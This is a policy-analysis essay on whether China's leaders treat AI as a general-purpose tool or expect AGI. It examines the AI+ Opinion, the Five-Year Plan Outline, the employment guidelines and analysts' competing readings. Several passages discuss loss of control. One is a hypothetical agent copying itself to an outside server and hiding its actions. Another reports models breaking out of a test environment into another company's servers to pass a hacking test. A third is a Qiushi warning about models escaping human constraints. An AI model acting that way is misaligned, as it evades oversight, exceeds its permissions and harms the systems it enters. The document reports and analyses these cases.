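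Other readers gave general AI little or no attention. Triolo lists it last among the technologies the plan promotes, after agents and embodied AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* does not include general AI among its three main lessons from the plan. The first lesson is that Beijing prioritizes wide deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation and treats AI as a general-purpose technology.

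Before the legislature adopted the Outline, Arcesati predicted much the same emphasis on adoption, along with heavy support for Chinese chips. She also wrote that the Party's leaders see AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology" because they expect it to help with everything from population ageing to climate change. She calls this attitude "techno-solutionist" and doubts that the economic returns will match these expectations. Her description is compatible with leaders expecting an enormous amount from AI without expecting AGI. The leaders she describes want AI in every sector and believe it has powers that no earlier technology had, but she associates the pursuit of superintelligence with the United States.

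## What the safety and employment provisions assume about AI

Officials who see AI as a tool will prepare for its mistakes and misuse. Those who expect it to be transformative also have reason to prepare for losing control of it, and for a labour market in which retraining no longer helps. China's planners name the risks of mistakes and misuse, and they plan for job losses that new jobs can offset. Their provisions on monitoring and emergencies are general enough to cover an AI that escapes control, but do not mention that possibility.

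### The named risks

In point 14 of the AI+ Opinion, the State Council (2025) told officials to guard against opacity, hallucination (making things up) and algorithmic bias in AI models. The Outline's only concrete examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to AI Safety in China, which calls them a narrow slice of the possible risks.

The Opinion's examples are faults in a product, while the Outline's are mostly harms that people cause by using one. For example, a medical model might invent a drug interaction, or a fraudster might use AI to copy someone's voice and trick their parents. The AI doesn't pursue a goal of its own in either case.

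Opacity is the only named risk that would also matter if a system escaped control. It could mean that a bank cannot explain why its model refuses loans or, much more seriously, that a laboratory cannot tell whether its model has developed a goal that nobody gave it. The State Council probably had problems like the bank's in mind, since it listed opacity beside hallucination and bias and asked for AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy".

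### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Both documents also call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The Outline makes these systems part of managing risk over AI's whole life cycle. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, describes that cycle as running from development and testing to deployment, operation and retirement.

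These systems would work for an ordinary tool. If several hospitals reported wrong doses from the same model, a regulator could warn the others and the developer could withdraw it. If an agent copied itself to an outside server, data centres could likewise be alerted and cut it off. But that would be much harder, because the agent might hide its actions or act faster than officials could. The State Council's Opinion does not explain how anyone would detect such an agent or who could order its shutdown.

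The wording alone is weak evidence that officials were thinking about loss of control, because they use the same sequence of monitoring, warning and response for other problems. In *筑牢国家网络安全屏障* (2026), a commentary in *Guangming Daily*, Sun Ruiting of Beijing Union University says China's cybersecurity system gathers information, monitors and warns, reports risks and responds. The State Council's General Office also asked for monitoring, early warning and a response mechanism for AI-related job losses.

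But the provision did have support from top leaders. AI Safety in China notes that the Outline's language closely follows Xi's remarks at a Political Bureau study session in April 2025, four months before the AI+ Opinion. Official attention to safety has also grown since the 14th Five-Year Plan, which mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. The premier's 2026 work report was the first to call for better AI governance, and the NDRC promised the same month to speed up work on a framework for preventing AI safety risks.

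Guidance for companies has since become more specific. In September 2026, during the national cybersecurity week, officials released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Sun, it sets minimum safety requirements for agents that act on their own and exchange data between systems. It also covers checks on training data, tests of "value alignment" (whether a model behaves in line with human values) and monitoring after release. A researcher worried about AGI would want all of these measures, and so would a company that lets an AI agent make purchases.

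### Jobs in the Opinion and the Outline

The State Council's AI+ Opinion calls for agents to work where labour is scarce or conditions are dangerous. It also calls for AI skills training, support for people returning to work, and more investment in innovation likely to create jobs.

Officials are apparently meant to assess how AI affects employment, though in CSET's translation they are to strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which reads as if AI would do the assessing. In its October 2026 guidelines, the General Office repeats the point about directing innovation towards job creation almost word for word and asks officials to assess the effect of AI applications on employment.

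The Outline adds measures to monitor AI's effect on the labour market and to help people keep their jobs, retrain and find work. AI Safety in China calls employment "a distinct and prominent concern" that appears in several parts of the plan. The planners are also counting on AI to create jobs.

Retraining works only if there are jobs that people can still do better or more cheaply than machines. A miner replaced by a robot can become a robot technician if the robots need human technicians. If developers built AGI and robots improved too, machines might soon do the technician's job as well. The planners' reliance on job creation therefore fits the tool view better than the transformative view. The evidence is imperfect, though, because few governments would tell people in a published plan to expect no work.

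### The October 2026 employment guidelines

The General Office of China's State Council published its guidelines on AI and employment on 23 October 2026 as Document No. 29. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, from job creation to social security. The tasks most important for judging how much job displacement officials expect are in the second area, which covers how employers introduce AI.

The General Office repeats the priority for dangerous jobs and jobs short of workers. It tells officials to be cautious about the "scope, strength and pace" of AI's introduction in labour-intensive industries, to limit the impact on workers. It also encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to explore an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), during which they would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

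At the freight forwarder with ten clerks, the owner might announce in January that an AI agent will take over most customs forms in July, and train some clerks to handle complaints or find new customers. The General Office only encourages firms to try such a buffer and sets no minimum length for it. A forwarder under pressure from cheaper rivals could dismiss the clerks at once without breaching this part of the guidelines.

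The rule on risk assessment is firmer. Where companies need official permission to enter a market, reviewers must assess the employment risk of any AI project that could cause large job losses. A city considering a licence for driverless taxis would presumably have to estimate how many drivers would lose work, and the departments concerned would have to arrange help for them. Officials have more discretion over how they assess projects in other fields.

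Workers who lose their jobs to AI can get career advice, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business if they qualify. Those with unemployment insurance should receive their benefits in full and on time. The General Office also wants more gig workers in the pension scheme for urban employees, and a larger trial of insurance against injuries at work. Its income distribution measures deal mainly with wages, such as pay for AI specialists and guidance on minimum pay for skilled workers.

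To create new jobs, the General Office wants eastern regions to build core AI industries, and central and western regions to take on work such as data labelling and making intelligent terminals. It also wants official standards for more new occupations and greater demand for existing ones such as AI trainer. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that new AI-related job postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose by 789 percent year on year between January and July. That growth is rapid, but without the number of postings we can't tell how many displaced clerks the sector could absorb. Data labelling is also an insecure source of work, because better models may need fewer people to label their data.

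### How much displacement do the guidelines assume?

The General Office does not forecast job losses. Its measures suit a situation where AI causes serious job losses in particular industries but most people can move to other work. It also assumes that officials can slow AI's introduction where too many people would lose their jobs. This need not conflict with the target of 90 percent adoption by 2030, because that target does not depend on how many workers AI replaces.

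Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, gives a similar account in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026). He says the guidelines are meant to prevent a "huge" short-term shock to the labour market. In his view, AI differs from the Internet because it replaces labour, and the range of work it can replace keeps growing. But he thinks people should not exaggerate the danger, because the state can control the pace of change and services such as tourism will create jobs.

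Many Chinese scholars compare AI's effect on workers to the "Engels' pause", the period of the Industrial Revolution when output soared while workers stayed poor. Zhou Wen of Fudan University warns in Yicai's *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (2026) that AI could cause another. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, calls such pauses a temporary feature of industrial revolutions and blames them on how people organise production, not on the technology. The comparison implies that workers will eventually recover, as they did in the nineteenth century. But factories then still needed workers to run the machines, and with AGI they might not.

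Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says this may be only a brief quiet period before AI has a larger effect on jobs, and wants the government to use it to prepare. He also considers the size of the coming shock highly uncertain, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. This uncertainty could explain why the General Office asked for monitoring and research without committing to a number. If the losses were far larger, retraining and unemployment insurance would not be enough.

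### What Li, Xi and Chen said

Senior officials talked about human control more directly than the planners did. In March 2026 Li Lecheng, the MIIT minister, told a press conference that he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety. AI Safety in China reports that he said AI must be used by people, serve them and remain under their control.

Xi made the same demand on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) includes it in his second point, on risk. Zhang Hongshi quotes the Chinese wording, which is more informative than the English summary. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ended the sentence by saying that AI must always remain under human control. He thus gave the safety measures in the Opinion and the Outline a purpose that covers both misuse and loss of control.

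Xi was speaking eleven months after the Opinion, so his words are only weak evidence that the earlier documents had that purpose. "Human control" also fits the tool view, since drivers must keep control of their cars even though cars have no plans of their own. Xi's sentence shows that he considers loss of control worth guarding against, but not how likely he thinks it is or how capable he expects AI to become.

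Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the magazine *中国网信* on 13 September. He presented better AI governance as a way to carry out the 15th Five-Year Plan's reforms of national security, as Caixin reported. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on the financial site JRJ, gives his six risks in order:

- hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to threaten political security;
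- AI finds software flaws and automates cyberattacks;
- foreign spies collect data with AI, and users leak secrets through foreign AI products;
- countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access to technology;
- opaque systems, poisoned data and unclear liability disrupt the governance of society;
- AI changes how armies fight.

Nearly all of these are things that people do with AI. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke notes that the essay does not mention human extinction and concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. But Chen did not think current AI was weak. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence that cyberattack and defence were becoming fully automatic, with "AI against AI".

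### "Intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The starkest warning is in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), a long article about the difficulties of governing AI internationally. It appeared on 16 November 2026 in issue 22 of *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. The name Qing Yuan (青原) appears without a title or affiliation and may be a pen name, which Party publications often use.

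The warning is a single sentence at the end of a list that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds people. Some Chinese readers take the phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), but Qing's claims about goals and survival are just as serious under either translation.

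Other passages go beyond the tool view. Qing calls AI unlike any existing technology and says that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes the limits of their abilities hard to predict. Qing's proposals are much milder. Because rivalry rules out a full agreement soon, Qing wants countries to begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also wants to leave room for innovation and does not ask anyone to slow down.

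The article may reflect a change at the top of the Party. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who earlier found little about frontier AI in the AI+ Opinion, says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qing also repeats Xi's July sentence on human control, so the warning could be an approved explanation of what Xi meant. Three days after the article appeared, Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump then said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The article's discussion of shared dangers could have prepared Party members for such an agreement, although China's account of the meeting is short.

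It may also be only the view of the journal or its author. In June, *Qiushi*'s website carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays from the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript*. In one, Yang Jianlei takes the opposite view, calling AI a new production tool with no independent consciousness and warning against treating it as a separate mind. Zhang Hongshi's *People's Daily* article, published two weeks after Qing's, lists loss of control among AI's risks but does not repeat the warning about an intelligence explosion or human survival. If the leadership had adopted that warning, other Party writers would probably have repeated it.

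This evidence makes the second interpretation more likely. Even so, the editors of the Central Committee's journal would probably not have printed the sentence if they thought the leaders found the idea absurd. The article shows that writers can now discuss a possible AI threat to human survival in the Party's most authoritative journal.

### Do ministries only list what they already regulate?

The risk lists may reflect ministries' responsibilities more than their expectations. Chinese regulators already had rules on personal data and deepfakes when the Outline came out, and AI Safety in China says that much of the Outline's safety content consolidates existing policy, such as algorithm registration. Chen's essay also fits this explanation. It puts political security first and lists espionage separately, and Chen is the minister responsible for protecting the Party's rule and catching spies.

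On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the internet regulator's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang said that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging, and also mentioned falling demand for traditional labour, which is not the regulator's responsibility. This shows that officials can name dangers beyond their usual work, so it is somewhat more informative that the Opinion and the Outline leave loss of control out of their examples.

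The idea that AI could escape human control was evidently circulating in Beijing when the Outline passed, so the planners could have known about the danger. During the legislature's session in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, a member of China's political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could do this, though he chairs a cybersecurity company and has a commercial interest in such warnings.

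Wang had evidence that the planners lacked, and cited models that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were taking a hacking test and apparently went looking for material that would help them pass. Zhong Yan describes the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, and writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

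Chinese officials thus seem to add a risk to their lists after they have seen an example of it. The lists in the Opinion and the Outline reflect fairly well what AI had done by 2025 and early 2026, but they are weak evidence of what officials expected by 2030. The employment guidelines are better evidence because the General Office had to plan for job losses that had mostly not happened yet. It chose advance notice, retraining and unemployment insurance, which would help people between jobs but not people whose work had disappeared for good.

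## Two readings: a tool for every sector, or diffusion and AGI together

The October 2026 employment guidelines are consistent with an AI that takes over many tasks but leaves people other work. Analysts outside China disagree about whether that is all the country's leaders expect. Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, thinks Beijing sees AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and is not racing to build AGI. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, thinks spreading AI and building AGI are two halves of a single strategy. They cite many of the same official documents, so much of their disagreement is about what the wording of those documents means.

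### Chan: a technology like electricity

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, writes that U.S. and Chinese officials agree that AI is enormously important, but only U.S. officials talk about a race to AGI. Many Americans expect AI to start improving itself soon and fear that the first country to reach that point would upset the balance of power. Chan finds almost none of this thinking in Chinese policy and offers three explanations.

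Chinese policy documents give dates for adoption but none for a sudden jump in what AI can do. Chinese executives also make slower forecasts than American ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. A senior DeepSeek researcher, in what Chan calls a rare warning, said AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Officials who believe the slower forecast have less reason to hurry. But the State Council's 2017 plan did set dates for technical breakthroughs, so leaving them out of the AI+ Opinion was a choice. Officials may have become less sure about timing, or may have thought such dates didn't belong in a document about adoption.

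Chan also argues that people in China do not see AI as winner-take-all. He quotes two speakers from an AGI summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works, as they did with electric cars. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which started in the United States before Chinese companies caught up in consumer applications such as WeChat. Their remarks are only indirect evidence of what officials think.

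Chinese officials seem less relaxed about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model for cybersecurity specialists. Two sources told Reuters that officials are deeply worried Washington could use it to exploit flaws in Chinese software (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). If even a temporary American lead is dangerous, catching up later may not be good enough. But this concern is about cyberattacks, and officials could hold it without believing in AGI.

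Chan's last explanation is that policymakers treat AI like electricity, computers or the internet. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that countries competed to make the most of it. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, similarly say that the Party's Recommendations treat AI as a general-purpose technology. The comparison explains AI+ well, including its resemblance to Internet+, but it works less well for the future because AI, unlike electricity, may help to build better versions of itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said publicly that AI will go beyond AGI and improve itself.

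Chan also thinks that *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in the few official texts that use it, means something closer to "general-purpose AI" than to AGI. After the Political Bureau used the phrase in 2023, the *People's Daily* explained that general AI can handle new tasks, whereas specialised AI can do only one kind of task. Its example was a system that combines text, images and speech, which ordinary models now do. But the newspaper also called general AI "strong AI", a term for AI with human-like intelligence, and said it could draw inferences as people do and solve problems creatively. The article therefore supports translating the phrase as either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI".

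### The three checks on conduct

Chan doubts that Beijing is secretly racing to build AGI, partly because officials use the phrase openly and there are public research institutes for general AI in Beijing and Chongqing. He also argues that if the government were racing, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, put computing power under central control, and push companies to keep their best models closed. In February 2026 he saw none of this.

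The government still rations Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is better for training models than the Chinese alternatives. In July it moved towards allowing limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to another Reuters report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping its Hopper chips, including the H200, to China, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

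A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have let most of those 600,000 chips in. One that expected it in fifteen years might do what Beijing is doing, because protecting Chinese chipmakers now could mean more computing power later. The chip policy is therefore good evidence that leaders do not think AGI is close, but weak evidence about whether they expect it at all. Officials also reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. That would have reserved the best hardware for developing new models, which suggests adoption was not their only concern.

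The government is also building a national network through which companies can buy and sell computing power, rather than taking it away from them. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the network's marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. A crash programme would instead concentrate chips on a few enormous training runs. Zhang's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials want computing power to become as easy to use as a light switch and expect the work to take decades. The network could still make central control easier later, since the industry ministry can now monitor computing power across the country, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports.

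Support for open models has changed the most. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. According to The Straits Times, the commerce ministry led meetings in mid-2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The NDRC also sent officials. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters.

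Days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The account also said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). In her Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop open releases but isn't doing so now. In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) welcomed the release.

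Chan wrote that a sudden change on any of these checks would deserve attention, and the proposed export controls deserve it. But a government could want such controls without believing in AGI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks officials might restrict future models because of the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests. He argues that officials support both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them.

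Open releases are also weak evidence for the tool view, because companies have their own reasons to release models openly. Webster notes that open models attract investors and talented staff, and that chip shortages make it hard for a start-up to serve all its users while training its next model. If other people run the model on their own machines, the start-up needs fewer chips.

### What the general-AI clause changes

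Chan published his essay on 15 February 2026, 18 days before the government submitted the draft Outline with its clause on exploring paths to general AI. The clause weakens his argument about translation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that analysts could safely read "general AI" as "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but no longer can, because the planners now list it separately from general-purpose large models.

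Most of Chan's argument still holds. He concluded that Beijing is not making an all-out, state-driven rush to AGI, and one cautious clause about general AI does not contradict that. The planners gave no date for it, and "explore" is a much weaker instruction than a government would give in a race.

However, China's leaders could expect AGI without racing to build it. They could let American companies pay to find out how to build it and plan to copy the result, as Yao described. They would then behave much as Chan's checks predict for leaders who expect only a tool. This possibility is the main weakness of the tool reading. Chan has good evidence that Beijing isn't racing, but weaker evidence that its leaders expect AI to remain a tool like electricity.

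### The tool reading elsewhere

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a similar case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and see today's AI as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough by itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also find no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project, and doubt that China's top leaders even consider AGI desirable.

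They say American companies are racing each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They also want to encourage cooperation between the two countries on AI risks, which gives them a reason to emphasise China's restraint. The essay in The Wire China also does not quite describe the tool view, because an adviser who calls current AI a step towards AGI expects, or at least allows for, something beyond a tool. Such an adviser disagrees with American laboratories mainly about how long AGI will take and which methods will achieve it.

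Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets NDRC officials, supports AI+ as an alternative to the pursuit of AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares Americans, who hope a large model will suddenly become godlike, to Daoists seeking immortality. Di compares Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who gets better at particular trades. Di's examples include AI in mines, ports and hospitals, and a laboratory system that runs drug experiments around the clock. Di suggests that AI's abilities may keep approaching the superintelligence Americans hope for without ever reaching it.

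Yet Di expects AI to change civilisation at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier machines replaced coachmen but created even more work for drivers. AI, by contrast, will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, Di says, because robots will even build and repair other robots. Employment would become a privilege, and society could split into people who control AI and people it controls.

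This combination makes the two views harder to tell apart. If one system can diagnose patients, another can design bridges and a third can repair the other two, they could replace as many workers as an AGI, even though none of them is general. Di, who supports AI+, rejects the American idea of AGI in his essay but still expects AI to end work for most people. The employment guidelines are written for much milder effects, so there is no sign that officials share this part of his forecast.

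At a panel on AI+ in Davos in January 2026, business leaders gave more ordinary reasons for the focus on applications. Dowson Tong of Tencent said people tend to imagine one supersystem called AGI, while companies in practice need many models for different purposes, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. Tencent sells businesses access to a choice of models, so it benefits if customers agree. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company had built models comparable to the leading ones with 1 percent of the resources and could not afford the "luxury" of simply adding computing power.

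Zhang's comment suggests that shortage explains part of China's approach. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's focus on efficiency, adoption and robots partly to smaller budgets and American chip controls, and partly to government policy. Four American companies alone had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. A country that cannot match that spending would concentrate on applications even if its leaders expected AGI.

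### Johnson: two pillars, one of them AGI

In his October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson argues that Beijing can pursue adoption and AGI together. In the two-part strategy he describes, frontier research would let China control general intelligence without depending on foreigners, and diffusion would produce economic growth that helps keep the Party legitimate. He argues that AGI moved from a distant research topic in 2017 to an explicit goal by 2025, and that the State Council tied it to the AI+ targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

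This argument depends on a series of documents, but only some of them mention AGI:

| Text | Does it use the phrase for general AI? | What Johnson concludes |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Yes, in one item on mathematical models and theory | General intelligence was already a research goal |
| Xi at the Political Bureau, October 2018 | No | Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs "presupposed AGI ambitions" |
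| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Yes, including in the title | A local government treated AGI as achievable |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Yes, in Johnson's translation | AGI had a research agenda with several subfields |
| Xi at the Political Bureau, April 2025 | No | Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable |
| MIIT meeting, June 2025 | Not in the passages quoted | AGI had become part of industrial strategy |
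| AI+ Opinion, August 2025 | No | "Applied AGI" had become a national benchmark |

The documents that mention AGI are mostly local, and Johnson mostly infers the connection to AGI in the national ones. He supports the claim about MIIT by citing an instruction to coordinate "general large models" and industry-specific ones, but general large models here are existing products such as chatbots. Johnson is also inconsistent about 2017. He quotes the phrase for general AI from that year's plan, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using it.

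Surprisingly, Johnson does not cite the Political Bureau's April 2023 instruction to attach importance to general AI, and he calls the April 2025 session Xi's next major intervention after 2018. The 2023 readout would have helped his case more than either of Xi's speeches because it shows that top leaders used the term themselves, though what they meant by it would still be in dispute.

Some of the local evidence supports Chan. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest in 2023 with more than 120 companies and opened a centre for applying general AI in industry. Anhui province held another, with more than 300 teams and subsidies for some projects that settled there. Both were competitions for applications, and the organisers seem to have used "general AI" to mean whatever large models could already do, perhaps because the phrase was fashionable and attracted money.

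The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is much better evidence for Johnson's view. The city government and two national ministries have supported it since its founding in 2020, and its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Parts of the Chinese state therefore fund research on AGI in a strong sense. This does not show that AGI is central to national strategy, since governments also fund many research institutes whose goals they consider uncertain.

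### Are agents "applied AGI"?

Johnson's boldest claim is that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national target when it called for the wide use of agents. But an agent can be useful while being far short of AGI. The freight forwarder's agent would count towards an adoption rate even if it could not write a school essay or plan a holiday. If such agents were applied AGI, there would be little left to race for, because China already has many of them.

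Johnson also writes that the State Council wants AI-native firms with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence". The Opinion describes only firms whose structure and operations are based on AI.

It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that the targets help AGI developers, which does not imply that AGI is the goal. An agent needs a model with fairly broad abilities to work reliably across a whole office, so wide adoption creates demand for better general models, which laboratories pursuing AGI can sell.

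Johnson expected the government to soon set more specific targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Ministries have since set targets for agents, such as the 1,000 industrial agents in the manufacturing plan. But none of the Outline's main indicators covers model capability. If the leaders had made AGI a national benchmark, there would probably be at least one official measure of progress towards it.

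Johnson is more convincing on the two pillars. The State Council wants applications to drive innovation, and planners have paired research with adoption in both the AI+ Opinion and the Outline. CSET similarly argues that although China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Chinese leaders clearly want frontier models as well as adoption, but Johnson doesn't establish that they expect those models to become AGI.

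### Does adoption help to build AGI?

Some researchers think that using AI in factories and shops could itself lead to AGI. American laboratories mostly expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes code and does research that produces the next, better AI. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers imagine a slower process in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, describes a model that understands language, images and its surroundings, controls a body, and learns from the results of its actions. For instance, a robot that dropped a box would grip the next one differently and remember what it learned.

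Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that existing data can only teach AI what people have already expressed, so AI has to enter more physical settings to go further. Local governments already fund training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks and record the data. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes China's top state-funded AI institutes as exploring alternative routes to AGI that involve embodied AI, alongside large models. On this theory, deploying a robot in a warehouse under AI+ also tests a route to AGI.

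In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a software system that records how agents use tools in real work and uses the records to train its models. The institute also reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, although the institute did not use that term and presented the work in line with the AI+ adoption targets. Research relevant to AGI can therefore go ahead under AI+ without anyone calling it AGI research.

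But adoption does not automatically give the laboratories the data and revenue they need. ZTE's warehouse agents produce records that belong to ZTE, and Chinese firms have little reason to share their data. The records might also be of limited use, since training on a million more customs forms would teach a model little about anything else. Revenue is uncertain too, because Chinese developers give away many of their models and keep cutting prices on the rest.

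Adoption can even slow frontier research when chips are scarce. Suppose a company has 10,000 H200s and needs 6,000 to serve its customers, leaving 4,000 for training. If demand grows by half, serving customers takes 9,000 and leaves only 1,000 for training. The officials who asked companies to use Chinese chips for inference were trying to ease this kind of conflict. The conflict suggests that Johnson's two pillars sometimes compete for the same resources.

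### Laboratories and officials want different things

Many heads of Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called it "our destination" in 2024, and Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after the attempt to reach it. They have commercial reasons to say this. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, for example, gave one of his interviews shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Liang's ambition seems to be more than promotion, because DeepSeek has pursued AGI for years while publishing its models. However, he repeated the goal to investors in May 2026, at a private meeting whose transcript later leaked.

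Officials mostly want practical results, and Qian thinks scientists have learned to present AGI research in those terms. State-backed laboratories use the AI+ sections on agents and science to justify this research, and academics write reports on how AGI could help manufacturing or public administration. Qian calls this a movement from below that is gradually gaining influence at the top.

Her best example is Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Political Bureau on AI in April 2025. Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Xi and his colleagues have heard from a scientist with a demanding concept of AGI, but that does not show that they accepted it. Qian also points out that the Outline's list of multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence resembles what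 leading scientists had been saying about AGI. This resemblance is weaker evidence of recent influence, because swarm intelligence was already a goal in the 2017 plan.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), specialists interviewed in September 2026 also described a divide between government and laboratories. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. In his view, Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is near, while Chinese leaders do not start with that conclusion in mind. His account supports the reading that the state expects a tool, but it also implies that the leaders could change their minds if the evidence changed.

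Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said Chinese companies believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most people think, and called himself an outlier for saying so. He cited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's stated goals and other labs' earnings calls. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, said science fiction had shaped how Western AI developers think about the technology, which he called a "hot take". If he is right, Chinese leaders may be reluctant to talk about AGI partly because they have read different things, and American expectations are not a neutral standard for judging theirs.

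Sheehan was talking mainly about the leadership and Chorzempa about companies, so both can be right. The view that laboratories aim at AGI while the state plans for the use of AI fits the evidence better than Chan's or Johnson's account alone. It explains why AGI comes up often in founders' interviews but rarely in national plans, and why the general-AI clause appeared without a target.

### Are the leaders hedging?

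Leaders who are unsure about AGI could prepare for both outcomes. They would put most of their effort into applications that are useful with today's AI, and a little into research that would matter if AGI proved possible. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. The clause in the Outline and the institutes in Beijing and Chongqing look like this kind of hedge.

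It is hard to tell from the hedge how likely leaders think AGI is. An official who gives it a one-in-ten chance by 2035 might fund a research institute, but so might one who gives it a one-in-two chance and believes nobody yet knows the right method. The small size of the effort suggests that leaders aren't confident AGI will come soon, but it doesn't help much in telling which of these two estimates is closer to theirs.

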